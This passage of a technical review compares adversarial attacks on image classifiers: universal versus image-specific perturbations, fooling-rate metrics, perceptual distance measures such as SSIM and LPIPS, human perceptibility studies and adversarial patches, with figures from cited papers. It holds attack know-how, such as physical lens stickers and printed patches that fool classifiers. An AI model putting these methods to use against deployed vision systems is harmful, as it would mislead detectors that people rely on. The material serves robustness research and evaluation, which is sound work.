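At equal norm and with perfect optimisation, a universal perturbation cannot beat image-specific ones. Let S be the set of perturbations within the budget. For any δ in S and any image x, L(θ, x+δ, y) is at most the maximum of L(θ, x+δ′, y) over all δ′ in S, since δ is itself one of the candidates. Averaging over images and then choosing the best δ gives

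$$\max_{\delta \in S} \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta' \in S} L(\theta,x+\delta',y)\Big].$$

If an error counts as 1 and a correct label as 0, this inequality compares error rates. The gap between the two sides is how much the highest achievable error rate falls when all images must share one δ. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, prove the same inequality and extend it to groups of images that share a perturbation. Merging two groups never raises the achievable loss.

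If a universal perturbation beats PGD in an experiment, PGD has failed to find effective perturbations that the norm bound allowed. An easy safeguard is to include the universal δ among the image-specific attacker's candidates for each image.

The norm also affects how much larger a universal perturbation must be than an image-specific one. In the two-image example, each image alone needs a perturbation of size 1. The universal perturbation (1, 1) still has an L∞ norm of 1, but its L2 norm is 1.41. With n images that each need a change to a different pixel value, the universal perturbation's L2 norm grows to √n, while its L∞ norm stays at 1. If two images need the same value to move in opposite directions, no single δ of any size fools both.

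In return, an attacker using a universal perturbation does not need to see the test image or compute anything for it. Mummadi and colleagues give the example of a semi-transparent sticker on a camera lens, which adds nearly the same perturbation to every picture. The attacker computes the perturbation once. Twenty passes over 10,000 training images take about 400,000 queries, or 8 per image if the attacker then fools 50,000 images, while PGD with 100 steps takes 200 queries for every image. The attacker usually needs training images similar to the test images, although *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) also surveys methods that use none.

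### The original budgets and the random-noise baseline

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used an L2 budget of 2,000 and an L∞ budget of 10, both on the 0–255 scale. They compared these with the average norms of an ImageNet image, about 50,000 in L2 and 250 in L∞. Each budget is 4% of the corresponding norm, but their root-mean-square changes differ by a factor of almost two.

| Budget (0–255 scale) | Share of the average image's norm | Largest root-mean-square change | Customary image-specific budget |
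|---|---|---|---|
| L2 2,000 | 4% | 5.2 | 765 |
| L∞ 10 | 4% | 10 | 4 |

Both are also about 2.5 times the customary ImageNet budgets, so published universal and image-specific success rates rarely describe perturbations of the same size.

With 10,000 training images, the fooling rates on the 50,000 validation images ranged across the networks from 82.0% to 90.3% under L2 and from 77.8% to 93.7% under L∞. The L2 perturbation had the higher fooling rate on four of the six networks, despite its smaller root-mean-square limit. DeepFool steps minimise L2 length, so clipping them at 10 may have left many pixel changes well below that limit.

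A perturbation of this size might fool a network just because it is large, so the team also tried random vectors with an L2 norm of 2,000. These fooled the network CaffeNet on 10% of images, while the universal perturbation fooled it on 85%. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Radji, 2022), a small student replication on another network and dataset, found that noise needed a norm of 10,000 to fool 40% of images, while a universal perturbation did so at 2,000.

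Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain the difference by the shape of the decision boundaries. If the directions to the nearest boundary were unrelated across images, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as large as the random noise needed to fool the network. They estimate that this noise has a norm of about 20,000 for most ImageNet images, which is √d times the norm of the shortest image-specific perturbation, where d is the input dimension. That puts the shortest perturbation at only about 50. The universal perturbation, with a norm of 2,000, is a tenth as large as the noise but roughly 40 times as large as the image-specific one. The team found evidence that the directions have much in common, because a random vector of norm 2,000 fooled 38% of images when they drew it from a 100-dimensional space fitted to the boundary directions of other images.

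A noise baseline has to match the perturbation in overall size as well as in its largest change. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a universal perturbation at an L∞ budget of 20/255 with noise drawn uniformly between −20 and 20. The noise had a negligible effect, but its root-mean-square change is 11.5, while many values of the universal perturbation sit at the limit of 20. Randomly changing every value by +20 or −20 would have been a stricter test, though the gap they found is probably too large for this mismatch to explain.

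### Fooling rate and attack success rate

The fooling rate counts every change of label, including changes on images the network had already got wrong. The attack success rate leaves those images out. Suppose a network labels 70 of 100 images correctly, and a perturbation turns 49 of those 70 into errors. It also changes the labels of 24 of the other 30, and 4 of these become correct. The fooling rate is 73%, the attack success rate is 70%, and accuracy falls from 70% to 25%. Shafahi and colleagues reported accuracy because the fooling rate counts corrected mistakes as successes for the attacker.

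If clean accuracy is c and the fooling rate is F, the attack success rate lies between (F − (1 − c))/c and F/c, with both bounds limited to the range 0 to 1. For a network with 56.4% accuracy, such as the AlexNet that Shafahi and colleagues attacked, a fooling rate of 97% implies a success rate of at least about 95%, while a fooling rate of 50% is consistent with a success rate anywhere from 11% to 89%. The difference between fooling rate and success rate therefore matters most for weak attacks, including random noise.

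### Direct comparisons

Wang and colleagues attacked a pathology foundation model, which is a network trained on a large collection of tissue images. A simple classifier on top of the model recognises nine tissue types, and its accuracy on unperturbed images was 97.37%. They optimised a separate perturbation for each image, one for each tissue type, and a single one for all images.

| Perturbation | Accuracy on the images used to compute it | Accuracy on unseen images |
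|---|---|---|
| One per image | 0.00% | 95.00% |
| One per tissue type | 1.42% | 29.80% |
| One for all images | 14.10% | 12.27% |

On the images used to compute the perturbations, image-specific perturbations outperform universal ones, as the inequality requires, and the gap is about 14 points. A perturbation made for one image has almost no effect on an unseen image.

The 14 points are not a clean measurement, though, because the attacks had different objectives. The image-specific and type-specific attacks maximised cross-entropy, while the universal attack made the network's internal features as different as possible from the original ones. The universal attack also used random masking, which helps it fool other models but weakens it against this one. The main text gives the budget of 20/255 only for the universal attack. The type-specific result on unseen images also suggests a training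 problem, because a perturbation for one tissue type could have done as well as the universal one by copying it.

Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, used PGD for both kinds of attack on a detector of AI-generated images, so their results are more directly comparable. Both attacks had an L∞ budget of 16/255, could change only a strip covering 22% of the image's height, and had to survive simulated resizing and compression. The detector mistook 5.5% of fake images for real ones without an attack, 34.5% under the universal perturbation, and 78.0% under image-specific ones. The AUC, which is the chance that the detector ranks a random fake image as more likely fake than a random real one, fell from 0.996 without an attack to 0.923 under the universal perturbation and 0.705 under image-specific ones.

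The accuracies in the same table suggest that the two attacks were not tested on the same set of images. Accuracy was 88.5% under the image-specific attack and 82.5% under the universal one. A detector that misses 78% of fakes can be 88.5% accurate only if fakes make up less than 15% of the images, and the dataset was supposed to be balanced. This makes the size of the gap between the attacks less certain, though its direction is still believable.

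Universal and image-specific perturbations can also be compared by how much extra budget the universal ones need. Mummadi and colleagues attacked networks that label every pixel of a street scene, and searched for the smallest L∞ budget at which 95% of the labels matched those of a different, chosen scene. The table gives the smallest budgets they found, on the 0–255 scale. Their defence, shared adversarial training, trains the network on perturbations that several images share.

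| Network | Image-specific | Universal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | about 2.8 | 19.9 | about 7 |
| Adversarial training | 11 | 62.5 | 5.7 |
| Shared adversarial training | 5.9 | 111.7 | 19 |

Which of the two defended networks is more robust depends on the attack. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that an image-specific perturbation can weaken edges already in a picture, while a universal one can only add new patterns. Their defence mostly trains the network to resist added patterns.

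Shafahi and colleagues found a similar gap on CIFAR-10. A network trained against universal perturbations kept 91.8% accuracy under a universal attack at 8/255, but only 17.2% under image-specific PGD, presumably also at 8/255. Resistance to universal perturbations is therefore poor evidence of resistance to image-specific ones.

### Fewer training images and other networks

Recent universal attacks find much stronger perturbations at the original L∞ budget. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) slightly change the network's weights and the training images before each update of δ. These changes lower the loss, so δ is trained against a harder target. The table shows fooling rates on the ImageNet validation set at 10/255. The last column is the average over the four networks that the attacker did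 not use.

| Network used to compute δ | Original algorithm, 10,000 images | Zhang and colleagues, 10,000 images | Zhang and colleagues, 500 images | Other four networks, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 93.3% (CaffeNet) | 97.2% | 96.1% | 56.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 93.3% | 88.1% | 69.1% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 62.7% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 97.8% | 96.6% | 65.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 92.9% | 83.9% | 68.5% |

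On VGG-16, the original algorithm's fooling rate was at least 20 points below what a universal perturbation of this size can achieve. Anyone who had compared it with PGD would have wrongly attributed that shortfall to the requirement that one perturbation work across images. Results also depend on the implementation. When Zhang and colleagues ran the original algorithm with 10,000 images, it fooled GoogLeNet on 55.0% of images, compared with the published 78.9%.

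Simpler attacks lose far more of their effectiveness when training images are scarce. With 500 images instead of 10,000, the fooling rate of plain gradient ascent on the average loss fell from 90.3% to 18.9% on ResNet-152. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), by Khrulkov and Oseledets, instead computes δ from the network's internal layers and reports a fooling rate of 56% from as few as 16 images.

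The number of training images needed seems to depend on the number of classes. Shafahi and colleagues found that their attack improved greatly once the training images outnumbered ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Wang and colleagues, who had only nine classes, found no significant gain from increasing the number of images from 900 to 100,000.

Universal perturbations lose more effectiveness when applied to another network than when computed from fewer images. In Zhang and colleagues' results, a perturbation computed on VGG-19 fooled the very similar VGG-16 on 95.5% of images, but one computed on AlexNet fooled ResNet-152 on only 38.9%. Wang and colleagues' perturbation lowered accuracy to 12.3% on the model they computed it for, and to 25.5% and 48.7% on two other pathology models.

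At equal norm, universal perturbations transfer less well between networks than image-specific ones, despite their reputation for transferring well. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) used PGD with an L2 budget of 6.0 to compute both kinds, aiming at chosen labels on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They took the images that fooled the network used to compute the perturbations and tested them on two others. The image-specific perturbations transferred more often for every target label. When the perturbations were shifted by more than eight pixels, the image-specific ones did no better than chance, while the universal ones still had some effect.

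## Measuring dissimilarity as people see it

Pixel norms do not depend on where in a picture a change falls or what surrounds it, so two perturbations can be equal in every norm even when only one is easy to see. A norm limit can exclude an image that looks the same as the original and admit one that looks different.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give numbers for both failures. For the first, they measured two CIFAR-10 images that another team had slightly rotated and shifted to fool a network. Both still look much like their originals, but in each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, the largest change was at least 0.87 out of 1, and the L2 norm of the change was at least 15.8, over 30 times the usual limit of 0.5.

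For the second, they ran three online studies with 399 people in total. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images, all from one of three sets: the originals, attack images meant to look normal, or altered images meant to mislead people as well as the network. The table shows how often people chose the right label.

| Norm and dataset | Size of the change | Originals | Meant to look normal | Meant to mislead people |
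|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4.9% and 4.5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For L0, a member of the team redrew the digits by hand in a photo editor while watching the network's output. For the other two norms, the last two columns come from nearly the same iterative attack at the same perturbation size. They differ only in that the team steered one version towards images with high structural similarity to the original and the other towards images with low similarity.

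The perturbation limits were generous. The L2 limit of 6 is twelve times the customary value, and the L∞ limit of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller limits might make it impossible to mislead people. Their test is also lenient in that a viewer can notice a perturbation and still name the object correctly.

Unaltered images of different digits can be close in L2, which is why Goodfellow preferred L∞. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) lists a 7 and a 9 from MNIST that are 0.996 apart in L∞ but 3.21 apart in L2, which is less than the L2 distance between a digit and a noisy copy of itself.

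### SSIM

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) motivated it in *Image Quality Assessment* by distorting a photograph of a boat in five ways, each with a mean squared error of about 210. All five versions are therefore about the same L2 distance from the original, with a root-mean-square change of about 14.5 grey levels. But their SSIM values are 0.99 for a change in brightness, 0.92 for stretched contrast, 0.77 for scattered black and white dots, 0.71 for blur and 0.69 for heavy JPEG compression.

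For a window x of the original and the matching window x′ of the altered image, the usual formula is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x') = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+C_1)(2\sigma_{xx'}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+C_2)},$$

where μ is a window's mean, σ² its variance, and σ_xx′ the covariance between the two windows. The constants C₁ = (0.01 × 255)² = 6.5 and C₂ = (0.03 × 255)² = 58.5 keep the ratio stable when a window is very dark or very flat. The first factor above and below the line compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and structure. The SSIM of a whole image is the average over all its windows. Identical images score 1, and the lowest possible score is close to −1.

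Take a window of four pixels with values 100, 120, 140 and 160, and change them by +10, −10, +10 and −10. The new values are 110, 110, 150 and 150. Both windows have a mean of 130, so the brightness factors cancel. The variances are 666.7 and 533.3, and the covariance is 533.3, which gives

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2 \times 533.3 + 58.5}{666.7 + 533.3 + 58.5} = 0.894.$$

The next table adds two variations. All three perturbations have the same size in every pixel norm, with L0 = 4, L1 = 40, L2 = 20 and L∞ = 10.

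| Original window | Change | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 120, 140, 160 | +10, +10, +10, +10 | 0.997 |
| 100, 120, 140, 160 | +10, −10, +10, −10 | 0.894 |
| 130, 130, 130, 130 | +10, −10, +10, −10 | 0.305 |

Brightening the whole window barely lowers SSIM. Alternating noise lowers it more, and the drop is far larger in a flat window than in a varied one. People likewise see noise more easily in a clear sky than in foliage.

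SSIM compares windows at the same position, so it handles movement poorly. In the earlier example of black and white stripes shifted by one pixel, the covariance becomes the negative of the variance, and SSIM falls to about −0.997. One of the rotated images in Sharif and colleagues' paper has an SSIM of only 0.36. They also found the opposite error. Swapping one actor's face for another's left SSIM at 0.95, while adding uniform noise to the original portrait lowered it to 0.87.

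### How well the measures predict ratings of pixel attacks

*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) examines which measures agree with human ratings. The team built a database of 360 images by running six attacks (FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and a version of BIM with momentum) at five settings each on twelve ImageNet photographs. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 viewers saw each image beside its original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The team then compared the average ratings with fifteen fidelity measures and three pixel norms.

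| Measure | Linear correlation, after fitting a curve | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAD (most apparent distortion) | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| L2 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| L0 | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| L∞ | 0.517 | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues found that L∞ came last of the 18 measures they compared, which supports their conclusion that pixel norms are unsuitable for measuring visible damage. But L2 tied for second in rank correlation, ahead of SSIM. PSNR has the same rank correlation as L2 because it is just the L2 norm on a logarithmic scale when all images have the same number of pixels.

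L∞ was the worst of the 18 measures at predicting what people notice, probably because it ignores how many values change, and the six attacks spread their changes very differently. It was also the norm that best kept different digits apart, but that result concerns whether an image keeps its label, which is separate from whether people can see the damage.

L2 is therefore a reasonable stand-in for visibility when comparing attacks that add values to pixels. The correlations are high partly because the damage in the database ranges from invisible to severe. Also, none of the six attacks moves pixels or repaints a region.

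### LPIPS

The learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares what a neural network computes from the two images. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) introduced it. Both images pass through an image classifier such as AlexNet. At each location in each layer, the network produces a list of activations, one for each of the layer's channels. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, takes the difference between the two images' lists, and adds up the squares. As Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) write it in *E-LPIPS*, the distance is

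$$d_{\mathrm{LPIPS}}(x,x') = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{i,j}\big\| w_l \odot \big(\hat a^{\,l}_{ij}(x) - \hat a^{\,l}_{ij}(x')\big)\big\|_2^2,$$

where â is the scaled list at location (i, j) of layer l, H_l and W_l are the layer's height and width, and ⊙ multiplies each channel by its own weight in w_l.

Suppose a layer has one location and two channels, with both weights equal to 1. If the activations are (3, 4) for the original image and (4, 3) for the altered one, scaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the altered image gave (6, 8) instead, the distance would be zero, because scaling removes the overall strength of the response.

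The weights come from fitting LPIPS to human choices. The 2018 paper's dataset contains 484,000 judgements on small image patches, most of them about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. Kettunen and colleagues report that LPIPS agrees with these choices 69% to 70% of the time, depending on the network, compared with 63% for both L2 and SSIM. People score only about 74%, because they often disagree with one another.

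Developers still test new measures on these judgements, as *A new Image Similarity Metric* (2026) does. The judged distortions include blur, compression, small geometric changes and the output of image-processing networks, but not attacks on classifiers. A measure that agrees well with these judgements may therefore not agree well with how people judge adversarial examples.

### Bringing an image to a chosen LPIPS value

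If an attack produces an image x′ whose LPIPS distance from x exceeds the budget ε, the simplest way to reduce the distance is to move x′ back toward x along the straight line x + αδ, where δ = x′ − x and α is between 0 and 1. The distance is zero at α = 0, too large at α = 1, and continuous in between, so it equals ε somewhere on the line, and bisection can find such a point. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, halve the interval ten times, which fixes α to within about a thousandth and takes eleven forward passes through the LPIPS network.

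Suppose the distance is 0.80 at α = 1 and the target is 0.50. The search tries α = 0.5 and gets a distance of 0.38, then 0.75 and gets 0.61, then 0.625 and gets 0.49, and settles near 0.63. If the classifier returns the wrong label only when α is above 0.7, the shortened perturbation no longer fools it.

Despite that failure, the attack might still succeed at 0.50, because a new run with a smaller budget could find another direction. This problem affects minimum-distortion attacks most, because their images lie just past the boundary. It is fairer to search over each attack's own budgets image by image, as for FGSM and PGD, and record the smallest LPIPS distance at which it succeeds. These distances give a robustness curve with LPIPS on the horizontal axis.

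A straight line between the original and attacked images is also wrong for some kinds of attack. The midpoint between a picture and its warped version is a double exposure rather than a weaker warp, and the midpoint between a picture and its patched version has a half-transparent patch. For a warp, the search should vary the displacement instead.

Laidlaw and colleagues also built two attacks that apply an LPIPS limit during the search. Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) adapts PGD, with steps and projections that approximate those for LPIPS distance. The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), which resembles the Carlini-Wagner attack, maximises a margin loss minus a penalty for exceeding the limit, and tries up to five penalty weights. With 40 steps for each weight, LPA needs about 1,000 forward and backward passes, roughly 400 through the attacked classifier and the rest through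 a separate LPIPS network.

The projection method affects how strong these attacks look. Against one defended network, PPGD left 45.2% accuracy with bisection and 28.7% with Newton's method. Newton's method follows the gradient of the LPIPS distance, so it can leave the straight line that bisection searches. When the attacked network itself supplied the LPIPS distance, bisection was stronger, leaving 43.3% accuracy compared with 49.7% for Newton's method.

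### Budgets matched by human judgement

Laidlaw and colleagues also measured visibility directly, across different kinds of attack. They showed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, an image from a 100-class subset of ImageNet and an attacked version of it. The two images appeared in random order for one second each, with a blank screen between them for a quarter of a second. Viewers said whether the images were the same or different, and the share of "different" answers is the attack's perceptibility. Viewers also called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so the baseline for perceptibility is 4.1%.

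The study covered seven attacks, each at three budgets. The attacks were L∞, L2, a JPEG attack that alters the coefficients of a compressed image, a smooth warp, a recolouring attack, PPGD and LPA. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, or roughly 670 answers for each combination of attack and budget. The paper also gives a figure of about 1,000 per combination, which does not fit its total. In the next table, the error rate is the share of all images that a network got wrong under attack. L∞, L2 and JPEG budgets are on the 0–255 scale.

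| Attack | Small, medium and large budget | Perceptibility | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 2, 4, 8 | 7%, 11%, 39% | 30.4%, 44.3%, 55.7% |
| L2 | 600, 1,200, 2,400 | 8%, 12%, 51% | 40.6%, 59.0%, 88.5% |
| JPEG | 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25 | 6%, 16%, 51% | 19.5%, 25.2%, 44.0% |
| Warp | 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 | 8%, 17%, 37% | 28.1%, 34.7%, 55.4% |
| Recolouring | 0.03, 0.06, 0.12 | 14%, 42%, 75% | 14.8%, 30.8%, 71.1% |
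| PPGD | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 7%, 9%, 25% | 47.9%, 68.6%, 91.8% |
| LPA | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 14%, 27%, 45% | 76.5%, 98.4%, 100.0% |

The medium L∞ and L2 budgets are almost equally visible, at 11% and 12%. Matching by visibility therefore pairs the usual L∞ budget of 4/255 with an L2 budget of 1,200, or 4.7 on the 0-to-1 scale. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, this L2 budget lies between the 2.95 obtained by matching ball volume and the 6.09 obtained by matching worst-case L2.

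The matching is looser across all seven attacks. Viewers called the medium recolouring images different 42% of the time, but the medium PPGD images only 9% of the time. Interpolating between the measured budgets allows a closer comparison.

| Attack | Error rate at 12% perceptibility | Error rate at 37% perceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 59% | 78% |
| L∞ | 45% | 55% |
| Warp | 31% | 55% |
| JPEG | 23% | 36% |
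| Recolouring | below 15% | 28% |
| PPGD | 73% | above 92% |
| LPA | below 77% | 99% |

L2 is the strongest of the five conventional attacks at both levels, as Laidlaw and colleagues also concluded. The error rates include images that the networks got wrong without any attack, but L2 still leads when these are excluded. At the medium budgets, the attack success rates without these images are about 46% for L2, 32% for L∞, 23% for recolouring, 15% for the warp and 12% for JPEG.

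The study also found that LPIPS computed with AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with perceptibility, higher than SSIM, L2 or LPIPS with any other network. This correlation is between averages for each attack and budget, which removes most of the variation between images, so LPIPS must be a less reliable guide to how visible a single perturbation is. Laidlaw and colleagues used a simplified version of LPIPS, without learned weights and with a square root over the whole sum, so the example distance of 0.08 would become 0.28.

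### One model for every attack

Each attack in those tables was run on a network trained to resist it, so the error rates depend on both the strength of the attack and the success of the defence. Laidlaw and colleagues also ran every attack at its medium budget on every network, which allows the attacks to be compared on the same network. The next table gives the accuracies in percent, with each column labelled by what that network was trained against. PAT is perceptual adversarial training, which uses a faster variant of LPA. One PAT network was trained with LPIPS computed from its own activations, and the other with LPIPS computed from AlexNet's.

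| Attack | Nothing | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | Warp | Recolouring | PAT, own activations | PAT, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1 | 81.7 | 75.3 | 84.8 | 77.1 | 90.1 | 72.6 | 75.7 |
| L∞ | 0.0 | 55.7 | 46.1 | 13.7 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 45.0 | 46.8 |
| L2 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 41.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 37.7 | 41.0 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 10.8 | 56.6 | 74.8 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 53.0 | 55.9 |
| Warp | 0.0 | 4.6 | 22.8 | 0.3 | 65.3 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 39.0 |
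| Recolouring | 2.4 | 37.5 | 31.2 | 21.0 | 2.9 | 69.3 | 45.1 | 40.8 |
| PPGD | 0.0 | 1.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 29.2 | 31.1 |
| LPA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

The undefended network can't be used to rank the attacks, because nearly all of them reduce its accuracy to zero. The PAT networks are the most neutral of the rest, since they trained on none of the five conventional attacks. L2 does the most damage on the first PAT network, but on the second, L2, the warp and recolouring are within two points of one another. L2 therefore has a clear lead on only some models, and part of that lead may come from a better search, because L2 and L∞ used the AutoAttack ensemble while the other three each used a single attack.

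At nearly equal perceptibility, L2 attacks leave each of the seven defended networks with lower accuracy than L∞ attacks do, including the network trained against L2 attacks.

### Attacks on the measures themselves

LPIPS relies on a neural network, so it is itself vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Kettunen and colleagues attacked it in two ways. First they looked for images that look very different from an original but have a small LPIPS distance from it. They added slight noise to a photograph and measured the LPIPS distance between the noisy copy and the original. They then moved the original as far as possible towards an unrelated photograph without exceeding that distance. With the network VGG, the result was about 16 times as far from the original in L2 as the noisy copy. In the second attack, they maximised the LPIPS distance while keeping the L2 change small, and it rose to 3.1 times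 the average LPIPS distance between different photographs in the dataset.

To remedy this, E-LPIPS averages the distance over many random shifts, flips, colour changes and rescalings of both images, and also modifies the network. The two figures fell to 3.0 and 0.63, while agreement with human choices stayed at 69%. A precise value requires at least 300 evaluations per image pair.

Older measures are vulnerable too. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) took 12,227 cases in which all the human judges agreed on which of two distorted patches was closer to the original. They perturbed the closer patch, by at most about 4 grey levels per value, until the measure rated the other one closer. Among the cases each measure had ranked correctly before the attack, PGD reversed the ranking in 78% for LPIPS with AlexNet, 54% for SSIM and 24% for L2. Changing a single pixel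 reversed it in 82%, 18% and 43%, respectively. Without an attack, LPIPS agreed with the judges in 92% of the cases and L2 in only 80%.

How much this matters depends on what the compared attacks optimise. PGD under an L∞ limit does not optimise for low LPIPS, so nothing steers it towards the images that Kettunen and colleagues found. It might still raise LPIPS, because a perturbation that disrupts one classifier's activations often disrupts another's. LPIPS would then overstate how visible the attack is.

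LPA and PPGD optimise LPIPS, so they have the same advantage under it that FGSM has under L∞. Even these two can't be compared fairly by LPIPS, because at the same limit of 0.5, viewers called LPA's images different 27% of the time and PPGD's only 9%. But neither attack could optimise the viewers' answers, and both still did well against attacks that viewers noticed about as often. PPGD reduced the accuracy of the network trained against L2 attacks to 22.0%, while the L2 attack reduced it to 41.0%, although viewers noticed PPGD's changes slightly less often.

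Replacing LPIPS with a more robust measure brings back the problem of scale. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) trained a version of LPIPS on adversarial examples and used it to limit LPA. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of Laidlaw and colleagues' AlexNet-based PAT network fell from 9.8% under the original attack to 0.2% under the new one, both with a limit of 0.5. The new attack may be stronger, but the equal limits don't show this, because R-LPIPS gives much smaller values than LPIPS to some perturbations and so 0.5 may allow a larger change.

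The same paper treats an LPIPS value above 0.5 as visible and credits this threshold to Laidlaw and colleagues. But viewers in the Laidlaw study missed most perturbations at that limit, and the two papers define LPIPS differently. Ghazanfari and colleagues also describe an L∞ change of 0.05 as nearly imperceptible. That is about 13 grey levels, and viewers in the Laidlaw study noticed 39% of L∞ attacks at 8 grey levels.

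Human judgment can also replace the distance measure. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) used a search in which people pick the candidates that look closest to the original, so it needs no computed distances. Around ten rounds of choices were enough to find a misclassified image. Different people's choices were consistent with each other and could differ from the ranking by L1 distance. This works for single images, but a benchmark with thousands of images and dozens of attacks would need far too many human choices.

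### Why pixel norms remain in use

A pixel norm is the same for everyone who computes it on the same scale, but an LPIPS value depends on the network, the layers, the weights and whether the formula has a square root. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, distances computed with AlexNet were about twice as large as those computed with ResNet-50, so a budget of "LPIPS 0.5" is hard to interpret unless the evaluator names the exact version.

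Norms are also easier to work with mathematically. The best small step under L2 or L∞ has an exact formula, as does the projection back to the budget, while PPGD has to approximate both. A certified defence can guarantee that no perturbation within a norm budget changes the label. A similar guarantee for LPIPS would have to account for the network LPIPS uses as well as the classifier, and it would protect against visible changes only as far as LPIPS matches human judgement.

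## Comparing adversarial patches with whole-image attacks

A patch attack limits where the attacker may change an image, but not by how much. If p is the patch and m is a mask that equals 1 inside the permitted region and 0 elsewhere, the altered image is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot p,$$

where ⊙ multiplies value by value. The perturbation is then δ = m ⊙ (p − x). It depends on the image underneath, so pasting the same patch on two photographs gives two different perturbations, whereas a universal perturbation adds the same δ to both.

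### Training a patch on many scenes

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wanted a sticker that would make a classifier output a chosen label in any scene. An ordinary perturbation would not do, because it loses its effect when the camera angle, rotation or lighting changes, as *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) explains. They therefore optimised the patch for its average effect over many situations:

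$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,t}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big].$$

Here ŷ is the chosen label, and A scales and rotates the patch according to t and pastes it onto image x at position l. At each step, the attacker draws some images, positions, scales and rotations at random, pastes the patch into each image, and averages the gradients with respect to the patch's pixels. If brightening one patch pixel helps the attack by 3 units in one image and hurts it by 1 in another, the average is +1, so the pixel gets brighter even though the attack gets slightly worse in the second image. This method is called expectation over transformation.

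In one demonstration, the network VGG-16 classified a photograph of a table as a banana with 97% confidence. After researchers put a printed patch on the table, the classification changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They also tested digital patches of various sizes, placing each at random positions on 400 images. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which was much less effective than a patch of the same size.

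Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, report that such a patch must cover about 10% of the image to succeed 90% of the time, or 35% if it is disguised. Their own patches covered 2% of the image (42 by 42 pixels out of 299 by 299) and sat near the corners to avoid covering the main object. When they optimised a patch for one image and one position, the network gave the target label in 91% of trials and some wrong label in 98%. But shifting the patch by a single pixel brought back the original label.

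Karmon and colleagues then trained patches at random positions in 100 images and tested them on 100 new ones. The network gave the target label 89% of the time and never gave the original label. These patches contained values outside the valid pixel range, which no image file could store, so the results aren't comparable with those of ordinary attacks. Patches clipped to the valid range are comparable, and they produced the target label 74.1% of the time and caused an error 78.9% of the time.

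Requiring a patch to work on any image makes it less effective, and requiring it to work at any position and angle weakens it further. An image-specific PGD attack is therefore best compared with a patch made for one image in one fixed placement.

### The size of a patch

A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of a 224 by 224 image and changes up to 7,500 values. If the patch is unrelated to the picture beneath it, and the values of both are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the root-mean-square change is about 0.4 and the mean absolute change about 0.33. The L2 norm of the change is then 0.4 × √7,500, or about 35.

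| Measure | 50 by 50 patch | Whole-image attack at 4/255, at most | Patch relative to whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, in values | 7,500 | 150,528 | 0.05 |
| L1 | about 2,500 | 2,361 | 1.1 |
| L2 | about 35 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| L∞ | about 1 | 0.016 | 64 |

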